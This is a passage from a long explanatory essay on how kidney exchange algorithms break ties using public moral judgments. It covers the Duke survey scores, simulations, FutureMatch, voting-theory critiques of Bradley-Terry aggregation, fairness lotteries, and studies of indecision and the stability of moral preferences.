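Pair 1 has the only type O donor, and every possible swap in this pool must include that pair, so only one swap can go ahead. The two largest swaps each have three pairs, so Q is 3. In one, donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3 and donor 3 to patient 1. The other works the same way with pairs 1, 4 and 5. In the second step, the swap with pairs 2 and 3 scores 0.070 + 0.236 + 0.011 = 0.317, and the swap with pairs 4 and 5 scores 0.070 + 0.103 + 0.036 = 0.209, so the program picks the first.

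Pair 6 gets nothing, although its patient has the profile that people favoured most. A two-way swap between pairs 1 and 6 would score 1.070, more than three times the winning total, but it would help two patients instead of three. Freedman and colleagues ruled out choosing a smaller group for its higher score because nobody in the survey had compared groups of different sizes. Freedman explains in her thesis that researchers could lift this restriction by asking people to make those comparisons, estimating new scores from the answers, and running the program without the condition on Q. She expected that people would not always favour the larger group. She asserts, without citing evidence, that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults, whereas her program with the condition would save the 100 adults.

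Q counts planned transplants, however, and many plans fall through. According to lecture slides by Dickerson (2018), only 10 to 15% of planned swaps and chains in the American national exchange led to a transplant. His remedy is to multiply the value of each cycle by the chance that the whole cycle succeeds. Suppose each transplant has a 50% chance of going ahead and one failure stops the whole cycle. A two-way swap then produces 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 transplants on average, and a three-way swap only 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375. The swap between pairs 1 and 6 would then be the better choice even for someone who cared only about the number of transplants. The kidney study's rule protects the number of planned transplants, which is easier to calculate than the number likely to happen but isn't quite what matters to patients.

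### Five simulated years

To test the scores' effect over time, Freedman and colleagues simulated a kidney exchange. Each day, some pairs joined the pool, others left, and the program chose a matching. Each match went ahead the next day with a probability of 0.5, to allow for late medical problems, surgeons declining a kidney and logistical trouble. Pairs without a match stayed in the pool. The team modelled the patients and donors on the national exchange where it could, and otherwise on the American population. It ran the simulation over five years, 20 times each with the standard program, which breaks ties arbitrarily, and the new one.

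Both programs matched about 61.7% of the pairs that entered the pool, so favouring some patients did not visibly reduce the total number of matches in these simulations. Each program finds the largest matching available on the day, but that choice affects which pairs are left the next day, so a tie-breaking rule could have lowered the total by leaving a pool that was harder to match.

The scores had a large effect on who got kidneys. The standard program matched about 62% of pairs regardless of the patient's profile. The new program matched patients with the top profile, YRH, nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one, OFC. As the team had predicted, YRC and YFH patients were also matched substantially more often than under the standard program, and ORC and OFH patients substantially less often.

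This is a big difference for a rule that only breaks ties. Part of the reason may be that a patient who loses a tie stays in the pool and may lose another the next day, perhaps to a newcomer with a higher score.

### Why the effect fell on hard-to-match pairs

In a second experiment, the team reran the simulations and sorted the pairs by blood type. Almost all of the change was among underdemanded pairs, in which the patient has type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Among these pairs, patients with high scores got matches much more often than before, and patients with low scores got them much less often. The other pairs got matches at high rates under both programs, and their profiles made little difference.

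Blood-type compatibility explains this. Types A and B are named after two markers on blood cells. Type O blood has neither marker and type AB has both. A patient can accept a kidney only if it has no marker that the patient lacks, so a donor never has more markers than the recipient. Across a whole cycle, therefore, the donors can't have more markers in total than the patients.

In an underdemanded pair, the donor has more markers than the patient. For example, a type O patient with a type A donor needs a kidney with no markers and offers one with a single marker. Another pair in the cycle has to compensate by offering a kidney with fewer markers than its own patient could accept. The kidney study calls such pairs overdemanded. They are scarce because the donor's blood type is already compatible with the patient's, so they usually need an exchange only when the patient has antibodies against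 the donor's kidney.

Underdemanded pairs therefore cannot help one another and must compete for a few overdemanded pairs or altruistic donors. In the worked example, pair 1 is overdemanded and the other five are underdemanded. Most of the ties that matter are over who gets to swap with a pair like pair 1. By contrast, a type A patient with a type B donor can swap with a type B patient who has a type A donor. Such pairs have a good chance of a match anyway, so tie-breaking affects them less.

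Freedman and colleagues expect the same pattern in real pools and with better-measured scores, and they take no position on whether it counts for or against using the scores. The argument from blood types supports their expectation, since it applies to any exchange. But the experiment leaves out the other main reason patients are hard to match, which is having antibodies that rule out most donors. According to Dickerson's slides, over 60% of patients in kidney exchanges have such antibodies, compared with 17% on the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors. Freedman and colleagues didn't report results for these patients separately, so it is unclear how much the scores would help or harm them.

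### Does only the order matter?

The gaps between Bradley-Terry scores don't measure how much more important it is to save one patient than another, so Freedman and colleagues checked whether the gaps affected the results. In a third experiment, they kept the order of the profiles but made the gaps very small, with weights falling in equal steps of 0.001 from 1 for YRH to 0.993 for OFC.

The results hardly changed. Other sets of weights with the same order also made little difference, and the team attributed the small differences to chance variation in which pairs entered the pool. Freedman and colleagues summarized the finding on a poster as "Order matters; differences don't".

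If an exchange allowed only two-way swaps, this result would be mathematically guaranteed. A program could go down the ranking from the top, keeping each patient it can match along with everyone already kept. With two-way swaps, this procedure always matches as many patients as possible and reaches the highest possible total score, and it never uses the size of the gaps between scores. Kratz (2024), in *Conflicting objectives in kidney exchange*, describes a closely related fact. An exchange with only two-way swaps can give some patients priority without losing any transplants, but in some exchanges with longer cycles or chains, giving some patients priority reduces the total number of transplants.

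Longer cycles cause trouble because they tie patients together. Getting a kidney to one patient may mean taking a particular second patient as well. Suppose that, in the six-pair pool, the patients in pairs 2 and 3 are YRH and OFC, and those in pairs 4 and 5 are YRC and YFH. Three is still the largest possible number of transplants, and the patient in pair 1 gets a kidney either way. The totals for the other two patients are:

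| Patients who join pair 1 | Original scores | Evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|
| YRH and OFC | 1.003 | 1.993 |
| YRC and YFH | 0.339 | 1.997 |

The two sets of weights rank the profiles in the same order but lead to opposite decisions. With the original scores, the top patient's lead is so large that the top and bottom patients get the kidneys. With the evenly spaced weights, the two patients near the top get them instead.

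This combination of profiles is not rare. There are 70 ways to choose four profiles and compare the best and worst of them with the two in between. Under the original scores, the group with the best patient wins all 70 comparisons. Under the evenly spaced weights, it wins 24, loses 24 and ties 22.

The third experiment suggests that contests between whole groups of patients seldom decided who got a kidney in the simulated pools. Perhaps most ties were between two individual patients, where only the order of their scores can matter. Freedman and colleagues wrote their program to handle longer cycles and chains, but they don't say what limits they used in the simulations or how often two groups competed. An exchange with more chains or different limits might have many more such contests.

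### How precisely would values have to be measured?

Where the finding holds, researchers only need the survey to rank the patients correctly. They don't need to know how much more people value one patient than another, so the scores' nine decimal places don't matter, nor does it matter whether they use the scores or, say, their square roots.

The ranking was also more stable than the scores. Freedman's thesis gives separate scores for the two halves of the sample, which saw the patients in opposite positions on the screen. ORH scored 0.065 in one half and 0.075 in the other, and YRC scored 0.245 and 0.229, but the order of all eight profiles was the same in both halves.

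Eight very different profiles are an easy test, though. A real exchange would need finer distinctions, and many of its profiles would have scores so close that a new sample of participants could reverse their order. A program that uses only the order also treats a small difference in scores the same as a large one. The model predicts that 60% of people would choose YFH over ORH, but the program would choose YFH in every tie where only one of these two patients could receive a kidney. Freedman later experimented with drawing the weights at random, which can reduce this effect.

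When the algorithm chooses between groups of patients, the sizes of the scores matter. To learn what those sizes should be, someone would have to ask people whether they would rather save the highest- and lowest-ranked of four patients or the two in the middle. A more precise version of the same survey wouldn't provide that information.

### An earlier system that looked ahead

The kidney study built its simulator with tools from *FutureMatch* (2015), an earlier project that also combined human value judgments with matching. In that project, Dickerson and Sandholm asked experts for a general goal, such as maximizing the total time transplanted kidneys last, and used software to work out how to achieve it. They thought people were good at choosing goals but bad at choosing the means.

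FutureMatch first estimates how much each possible transplant would contribute to the goal. When the goal was long-lasting kidneys, it used records of all living-donor kidney transplants in the United States since 1987, about 75,000 according to Dickerson's slides. It then estimates how useful each kind of pair or altruistic donor would be if the exchange kept them for later. Dickerson and Sandholm call this second estimate a potential. They sorted pairs into 16 kinds by the blood types of patient and donor, and altruistic donors into four, then ran many simulated exchanges to find potentials that worked well.

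On the day of a match, the program lowers the value of each transplant according to the potentials of those involved. In an example from the slides, an altruistic type O donor has a potential of 2.1, and a pair with a type O patient and a type AB donor has a potential of 0.1. If a transplant is worth 1, giving this donor's kidney to this pair is worth

1 − 0.5 × (2.1 + 0.1) = −0.1.

The value is negative because the donor could start a longer chain elsewhere, while few patients can use the AB kidney that the pair offers in return. FutureMatch will make the match only if the rest of the chain makes up for the loss. It may hold a donor back so that more patients benefit later, whereas the kidney study's program always arranges as many transplants as it can today.

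*FutureMatch* can also balance the number of transplants against fairness. An exchange can count a hard-to-match patient as 1 + β patients, where somebody has to choose β. If β is 0.5, two hard-to-match patients count as much as three others. In tests on real exchange data, *FutureMatch* gained enough from looking ahead that, even with a goal that favoured disadvantaged patients, it did better on the plain efficiency goal than standard matching that pursued efficiency alone. By 2018, according to Dickerson's slides, UNOS was using the system to help with policy recommendations.

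The method has since spread to other organs. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) trains potentials to imitate a planner who knows in advance which patients and hearts will arrive. On historical US data, the resulting policy did considerably better than current US policy across the whole patient population.

An exchange could in principle combine the two approaches by taking its goal from the public and using potentials to pursue it, but the Duke scores would not be suitable as they stand. FutureMatch adds up the values of transplants without first fixing how many there will be, so a YRH patient with a score of 1 could outweigh a YRC, a YFH and an ORH patient together, whose scores sum to 0.41. With the evenly spaced weights, those three patients would together count for almost three times as much as the YRH patient. The choice between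 the two sets of weights, which made little difference in the kidney study, would then affect how many people got a kidney.

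## How should one algorithm serve people who disagree?

The kidney study's algorithm breaks every tie between a 30-year-old heavy drinker (YFH) and a 70-year-old light drinker (ORH) in favor of the YFH patient, although the Bradley-Terry scores predict that about 40% of people would choose the ORH patient. It would make the same choice whether 49% of people disagreed or none did.

The 40% are always outvoted on these ties, and the ORH patients never get the kidney. These are separate problems because the survey respondents weren't the patients. Some remedies give the outvoted respondents more say, while others give the patients more equal chances of getting the kidney.

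### Drawing a different opinion for each donor

In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman went back to the survey answers and replaced the single list of scores with a whole range of possible lists. She used a model that economists developed to study demand for cars, since car buyers also differ in what they care about. In her version, each person values a patient at

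value = β₁ · (1 if aged 30) + β₂ · (1 if a rare drinker) + β₃ · (1 if otherwise healthy) + ε,

where ε is a random error and the three βs are that person's own weights. The person's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights vary from person to person along a bell curve, and fitting the model means finding the averages, spreads and correlations that make the survey answers most probable. The correlations can show, for example, whether people who care a lot about age tend to care less about drinking.

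Freedman's model keeps each person's 28 answers together, unlike the kidney study's model. It can therefore distinguish a population with two firmly opposed groups from one in which everybody wavers, even if the answers split 60 to 40 in both.

Whenever a new patient-donor pair joins the simulated exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random and assigns it to the donor. The weights don't represent the donor's own views. The program uses them to value every patient who could receive that donor's kidney, from 0 to 1, and as before, it uses these values only to break ties. Most donors are assigned weights that favour the young, but a few are assigned weights that put a 70-year-old light drinker near the top.

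Freedman simulated five years of matching 50 times with each of three programs. One weighted all patients equally, one used the kidney study's scores, and one used the drawn weights. All three matched about 62% of patients. Almost every YRH patient got a kidney when the program used the kidney study's scores. With the drawn weights, each profile's match rate fell between its rates under the other two programs.

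Her main measure was the average rank of the patients who got a match. For each transplant, she checked where the donor's drawn weights placed the recipient among the eight profiles, with 1 as the best. The median was 4.06 with equal weights, 3.66 with the kidney study's scores and 3.24 with the drawn weights. She concluded that drawing weights satisfies the group's preferences better.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure favours the method. The new program picks patients who rank highly according to the drawn weights, and Freedman then used the same drawn weights to judge all three programs. Suppose that one donor's kidney could go to either a YFH or an ORH patient, that nothing else depends on the choice, and that opinion splits 60 to 40. The two ways of breaking the tie would compare as follows:

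| | Fixed scores | Drawn opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys that go to the YFH patient | 100% | 60% |
| Decisions that agree with the drawn opinion | 60% | 100% |
| Decisions that agree with another person, picked at random | 60% | 52% |

The last figure is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. Drawing opinions does slightly worse when measured against people who had no part in the decision, because siding with the majority every time agrees with the most people. The argument for drawing has to be about fairness, since 40% of the people get about 40% of the decisions, which average rank doesn't measure.

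The method also has a side effect that no moral view supports. Suppose pair 1 can swap with either pair 2 or pair 3. With fixed scores, patient 1 adds the same amount to both swaps, so the choice depends only on patients 2 and 3. With drawn weights, the amount patient 1 adds depends on the weights attached to the other pair's donor, so it can differ between the swaps. Patient 2 can therefore lose to patient 3 because of the weights the program happened to attach to patient 2's own donor. Using one set of drawn weights for the whole day's matching would remove the problem.

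### Letting models of people vote

Another approach is to model each person separately and combine the models by voting. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did this for self-driving cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, or about 14 per person. They used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as the number of victims and their ages. They then combined the individual models into one summary of the population. When a car faces a dilemma, the system uses the summary to estimate how people would rank the available outcomes, then applies a voting rule to choose one.

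Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for their type of summary, all the common rules accept the outcome with the highest average score. This makes the system fast, but the vote adds little. The summary averages everyone's weights and treats the remaining variation as random noise, so if the population consists of two opposed camps, their disagreement is lost before the vote takes place.

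Noothigattu and colleagues criticized the kidney study for not using explicit aggregation or voting. Freedman and colleagues describe their scores as a way of aggregating moral judgments, and mention votes by individual models as an option for problems where the relevant features are clear.

In a tie between two patients, voting wouldn't help the minority, because every standard voting rule sides with the majority when there are only two options. The YFH patient would win each time by 60 to 40. Voting could make a difference when the exchange has to choose among several groups of patients, but then the models would have to judge whole groups, and the Duke survey asked only about individuals.

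### The vote inside the Bradley-Terry model

Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to many people's answers turns out to be a form of voting too. When every pair of options comes up equally often and each option has its own score, the best-fitting scores satisfy this equation for every option i:

Σⱼ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ) = Σⱼ (share of people who chose i over j).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for i, and the right side is the number i actually had. A higher score means more predicted wins, so ranking the options by score is the same as ranking them by how often people chose them. This is the Borda count, which gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks them above a rival.

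*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the link to Borda for populations whose members differ in ways the model can't see. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models toward outputs that people preferred in comparisons.

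The kidney study meets the conditions exactly, since every participant judged all 28 pairs and the direct fit gave each profile its own score. The eight profiles do rank the same by score as by win rate. Since the order was nearly all that mattered in the simulations, the team could have ranked the profiles by how often people chose them, without the model.

Suppose 100 people compare three patients in this kind of vote. Sixty of them care most about age and rank the patients YFH, ORH, ORC. The other 40 care most about drinking and rank them ORH, ORC, YFH.

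| Patient | Comparisons won | Share won | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORH | 40 against YFH, 100 against ORC | 70% | 1.36 |
| YFH | 60 against ORH, 60 against ORC | 60% | 1.00 |
| ORC | 40 against YFH, 0 against ORH | 20% | 0.29 |

With these scores, an exchange would give every tie between YFH and ORH to the ORH patient, against the wishes of 60% of the people. The model predicts that 58% would choose ORH, but only 40% did. ORH's score is high because everyone prefers ORH to ORC. If the researchers had left ORC out of the survey, YFH would have come first. So the order of two patients can depend on which other patients the researchers asked about.

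The same could have happened in the real survey. The 60% for YFH over ORH is only a prediction from the scores, so most respondents may have preferred ORH.

Whether the result in the example is a mistake depends on what the vote is for. ORH is everyone's first or second choice, while YFH comes last for 40 people. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over options that a narrower majority prefers. Critics object that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones.

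Theorists assess voting rules by checking them against axioms, basic conditions that a good rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) used two in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers a to b, the final ranking puts a above b. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule chooses that ranking. In the example, the majorities favour the order YFH, ORH, ORC. The Bradley-Terry scores give a different order, so they violate pairwise majority consistency. They do respect the unanimous preference for ORH over ORC, as Bradley-Terry scores always do when each option has its own score.

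Ge and colleagues proved that scores built from attributes can break both conditions. A single set of attribute weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees. Their proof uses an artificial case with near-duplicate options, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The result matters for the Duke approach because a survey with ten attributes would need attribute-based scores.

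Researchers have proposed several ways to address these failures. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that ranks options by how many majority contests they win, as far as attribute weights allow, and never reverses a unanimous preference. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that weighting some comparisons more heavily can make a Bradley-Terry fit meet both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates these conditions less often than the standard fit. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers a set of fitting methods, each corresponding to a different voting rule, so that developers can choose the rule deliberately.

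The two conditions protect majorities and unanimous groups, but they don't help the 40% in the example. A rule that met the majority condition would break the tie in favor of YFH instead of ORH every time. A rule can therefore satisfy both conditions even if a large minority loses every dispute.

Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. In the Duke survey, someone who slightly favoured the younger patient counted as much as someone who thought that choice outrageous. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants and learns from its users' choices. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This spares the majority a small nuisance but seriously harms students who can't afford college without the grants. Siththaranjan and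 colleagues proved that no method can always recover average strength of preference from comparisons alone.

The Borda count can also reward lying. If the 60 people in the example falsely say they prefer ORC to ORH, ORH wins only 40% of its comparisons and ORC wins 50%. YFH, their favourite, still wins 60% and now comes first. The Mechanical Turk participants had no reason to lie, but patients or hospitals with a stake in a real exchange might.

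### Does averaging override minorities?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging method that Noothigattu and colleagues used. They imagined a majority and a minority, each made up of people with identical views. Each group has a list of weights, one for each feature of a case, and the system averages the lists in proportion to the groups' sizes. They then calculated how often the system chooses the minority's preferred outcome when the groups disagree.

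It gets its way less often than its numbers would suggest, even when everyone is honest, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. For a minority of 40%, their geometry gives these results:

| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37% |
| 83% | 26% |
| 94% | 11% |

When the groups hold nearly opposite views, their weights almost cancel out, and most of what remains comes from the larger group. The minority does even worse if people can exaggerate their views. Feffer and colleagues show that there may then be no stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group gains by changing its report. If there is a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

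The kidney study pooled answers instead of averaging weights, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. Under its scores, the same type of patient wins every tie of a given kind, but a minority can still get the result it prefers in some kinds of tie. For example, a person who puts age first, then drinking, then cancer disagrees on four of the 28 pairs with a person who puts drinking first, then age, then cancer. The study's ranking matches the second person's choice on one of these pairs, ORH against YFC, and the first person's choice on the other three.

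Conitzer and colleagues argue that individual mistakes cancel out, but this answers the objection only if the minority is mistaken. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral questions with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Anyone could check the ox's weight, but an average of moral judgments may just reflect the prejudices of the majority, such as hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe.

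Any rule for breaking ties will override somebody, including a committee's points table, which is made without counting how many people disagree with it. The results of Feffer and colleagues are a reason to combine opinions differently, but they don't weaken the case for asking people. One alternative the researchers discuss is random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random for each decision and follows that person's preferences. A 40% minority then wins about 40% of disputes, and nobody gains by lying. They also discuss replacing averages with medians, which are harder to manipulate.

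Freedman's drawn weights come close to random dictatorship. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a similar principle for language models, with influence in proportion to a group's share of the population. Random dictatorship will sometimes pick someone whose views nearly everyone finds repugnant. That danger is small in a kidney exchange like Freedman's, because the person's views could affect only how the program weighs age, drinking and cancer, and only when it chooses among matchings that help equally many patients. The danger would be much harder to accept in a self-driving car that might hit someone.

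### Giving patients equal chances

Giving each opinion some influence does little for patients whom nearly everyone ranks low. OFC patients lost almost all their comparisons in the survey, so they would also lose most ties under drawn weights. A lottery among patients would help them more.

Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs* (2021), developed a way to run one without giving up any transplants. Their program lists all the matchings that reach the maximum size, gives each a probability, and draws one. It sets the probabilities so that patients' chances are as equal as possible, for instance by making the lowest chance as high as it can be. In their example, there are three such matchings:

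| Matching | Patients who get a kidney |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | 2, 3 and 4 |
| C | 3, 4 and 6 |

A program that always chose A would leave patients 4 and 6 with no chance. Choosing each matching a third of the time would give patients 1 and 6 a one-in-three chance and patients 2 and 4 a two-in-three chance. The fairest lottery is a coin toss between A and C, with B left out. Patient 3 is then certain to get a kidney, and each of the other four has a one-in-two chance.

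Real pools offer far more choice. In simulated American pools with 70 members, Farnadi and colleagues found an average of 788,673 maximum-size matchings, which between them helped 10,953 different sets of patients. Standard software returns one of these matchings. When the researchers changed the software's random seed, which should vary its arbitrary choices, it returned the same matching every time. In the larger pools, the worst-off patient's chance of being matched under standard software was close to zero. So an arbitrary tie-break is not the same as a fair lottery, and the kidney study's comparison program may have favored some individual patients over others even though it treated the eight profiles alike.

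A lottery can't help a patient who isn't in any maximum-size matching. In the six-pair pool described earlier, pairs 2 to 5 would each have an even chance, but pair 6 would still have none. Farnadi and colleagues tested also accepting matchings with one transplant fewer than the maximum. In pools of 70, this put 98 to 99% of patients in at least one acceptable matching. Somebody would have to decide whether giving more patients a chance is worth occasionally losing a transplant.

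This kind of lottery ignores the public's views about age, drinking and cancer. Some people would want that, including the participants in the first Duke survey who said age should not count. Others would object to giving a 70-year-old the same chance as a 30-year-old. Freedman's method amounts to a lottery in which public opinion influences the odds, so an ORH patient might have about a 40% chance against a YFH patient, and an OFC patient almost no chance against a YRH patient. An exchange could also guarantee every patient a minimum chance and let public opinion influence how the remaining chance is divided.

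Scale is a practical obstacle. For half of the larger pools, the fastest method for listing every maximum-size matching didn't finish within 30 minutes, and the American national exchange has had several times as many patients in a single run as those pools. Farnadi and colleagues also tried listing just enough maximum-size matchings to include everyone who appears in at least one, which was fast for most pools. *Fairness Without Discrimination* describes an approach that needs less computation. It estimates each pair's chance of a match under ordinary rules and uses that estimate to set the pair's priority.

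## Do people give the same answer twice, and do they always want to choose?

Most methods for handling disagreement between people assume that each person's own answers are fixed. The kidney study asked participants about each pair of patients once and required a choice, so a reluctant guess counted as much as a firm conviction. The Duke group later tested both parts of this design by letting people decline to choose and by asking them the same questions again on other days.

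### Letting people flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) first had about 120 Mechanical Turk workers judge the same 15 pairs of patients. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. Half of the workers had to choose one patient from each pair. The others could also answer that they would flip a coin, and did so 30% of the time.

A researcher could discard these answers or count each one as half a vote for each patient. Discarding them makes sense if the people who flipped would otherwise have split like everyone else. Half-votes make sense if they would have split evenly. The results fit neither assumption:

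| Group | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% |
| Could flip a coin, flips discarded | 89% |
| Could flip a coin, flips counted as half-votes | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that about 70% of the coin flips would have been votes for the more popular patient without the coin option. Many people apparently leaned one way but still preferred not to decide. McElfresh and colleagues report that chance would produce such gaps less than 1% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the certainty, because their test treats all the votes as independent even though each person cast 15.

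Letting people flip a coin greatly changed the answers to some questions. On one, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. Of the 62 who could flip instead, 22 picked that patient and 35 chose to flip. So a 90% majority may consist largely of people who would rather leave the choice to chance.

People seem more likely to want a coin flip when the patients differ only slightly. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most people preferred a coin flip when that was an option. A program trained on the forced choices would favour the lighter drinker every time. The kidney study used much larger differences, such as one drink a month against five a day, so fewer of its participants may have wanted a coin flip,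 but a real exchange would have many patients who differ only slightly.

### Why people decline to choose

Philosophers usually discuss coin flips as a response to two options of equal value. McElfresh and colleagues thought people might have other reasons, and they turned several into mathematical models. In each model, a person attaches a value u to each patient, and a threshold λ affects how readily the person flips. Every possible answer gets a score S, and its probability is

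P(answer) = e^S(answer) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B) + e^S(coin)).

In the model for similar patients, the score for choosing A is u(A) − u(B), the score for choosing B is u(B) − u(A), and the score for flipping a coin is λ. Suppose λ is 1. If the patients have equal value, the person flips the coin 58% of the time and chooses each patient 21% of the time. If A is worth one point more than B, the person flips the coin 47% of the time, chooses A 47% of the time and chooses B 6% of the time.

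The other models score the options differently. If people flip because both patients deserve the kidney, the score for choosing a patient is that patient's own value, and the coin's score is twice the lower of the two values, minus λ. The coin then becomes more attractive when even the lower-valued patient has a strong claim. If people flip because neither patient seems deserving, the coin keeps a fixed score of λ and has the highest score when both patients have low values.

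To compare the models, the researchers ran a second survey, in which each person judged 40 randomly generated pairs. They fitted every model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. The table shows for how many people each model made the best predictions. It leaves out 26 people who had the coin option but never used it.

| Model | When the person wants to flip | Coin allowed (106 people) | No coin allowed (132 people) |
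|---|---|---|---|
| Similar patients | Their values are close | 29 | 26 |
| Very different patients | Their values are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Both deserving | Both values are high | 22 | 1 |
| Neither deserving | Both values are low | 8 | 1 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard choice model | No special reason | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | No reason | 1 | 6 |
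| Neural network | Learned from the answers | 30 | 61 |

No model was clearly best. Among the models that include a reason for flipping a coin, the similarity model fitted the most people when a coin flip was an option, followed by the model in which both patients deserve the kidney. But for a typical person, this "both deserving" model gave the actual answers a probability of about 44%, compared with 43% for similarity, 41% for the standard model and 33% for guessing. The neural network did best for some people, but for the median person with a coin option it did slightly worse than guessing, probably because it had memorised the 20 answers it was trained on.

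A good fit doesn't prove that a model describes someone's reasoning. One model assumes that people flip a coin because the patients are very different. It did well among people who weren't given the option to flip, but McElfresh and colleagues find that motive hard to understand. Twenty answers per person are probably too few to identify anyone's reasons.

What an exchange should do depends partly on why people choose a coin flip. Someone who sees two patients as equal may not mind how the program breaks the tie, but someone who thinks both deserve the kidney may want a lottery, because an arbitrary rule wouldn't give them equal chances. Psychologists have also found that people facing moral choices often don't want to "play god". Choosing a coin flip for that reason is closer to abstaining, and the exchange learns little from it about either patient. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers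 also gave language models the option of a coin flip.

### The same question, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs, three meant to be easy and three meant to be hard, appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients and features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

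The first study described patients by years of life gained from the transplant, child dependents, drinking and past serious crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. It also showed each repeated pair twice per session, so a person could answer the same pair up to 20 times. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, would work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents, had waited three years, would work 40 hours a week and was obese. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

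Many people dropped out, so the analysis covers the 19 of 30 people in the first study and the 52 of 82 in the second who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match that person's more common answer:

| Study | Pairs meant to be easy | Pairs meant to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| First (19 people) | 99.0 to 99.5% | 89.7 to 95.3% |
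| Second (52 people) | 99.0 to 99.6% | 85.8 to 87.9% |

Only one of the three hard pairs in the first study divided people as much as the researchers had intended, and people's answers to that pair were the least stable.

These percentages are easy to misread because stability cannot fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would score about 59% on average. The published averages and spreads imply that, in the second study, a person who answered the same hard pair twice would give different answers about one time in five.

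People also differed widely in how consistent they were, which the averages don't show. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated pair. On one hard pair, 20 people gave the same answer every time, while four gave their usual answer less than 60% of the time. Accidental choices probably explain little of this inconsistency, because people in the second study were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

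In the kidney study, people's answers on the easy pairs were probably stable. On the close ones, some participants would have answered differently the next day, but if they wavered at random, about as many would have switched in each direction. A survey's ordinary margin of error already allows for that. Practice would distort the results more if it moved most people the same way, and Boerstler and colleagues didn't test whether the group's totals shifted. Wavering is a bigger problem for a program that models one person, because it has no other people's answers to balance that person's.

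### Does each person keep to one rule?

The repeated pairs made up only a tenth of the questions in the first study and a fifth in the second. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. They had the models predict a choice for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million of them in the second study, and counted how often two models made the same prediction. For comparison, they simulated people who followed a fixed list of rules. In the second study, these simulated people gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then considered elderly dependents if the waits were equal, and so on.

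| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of one real person | 81% | 80% |
| Different real people | 75% | 73% |
| Different sessions of one simulated rule-follower | 88% | 89% |

These figures come from random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Simpler linear models agreed somewhat more often but gave the same pattern.

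The simulated people never changed their rules, so their missing 11 or 12 points must come from the difficulty of learning a rule from a single session. Agreement between real people's sessions was another seven to nine points lower. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But sessions would also agree less often if people kept the same rule and wavered on close calls, so the comparison can't show that the rule changed.

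Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with others. The gap may be small partly because the two comparisons used different amounts of data. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare one person's sessions were trained on one session each and so contained more error. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably have been larger.

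Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Patients were now described by eight features, and six pairs again appeared twice per session. On average, 6 to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the pair. People were most consistent on pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

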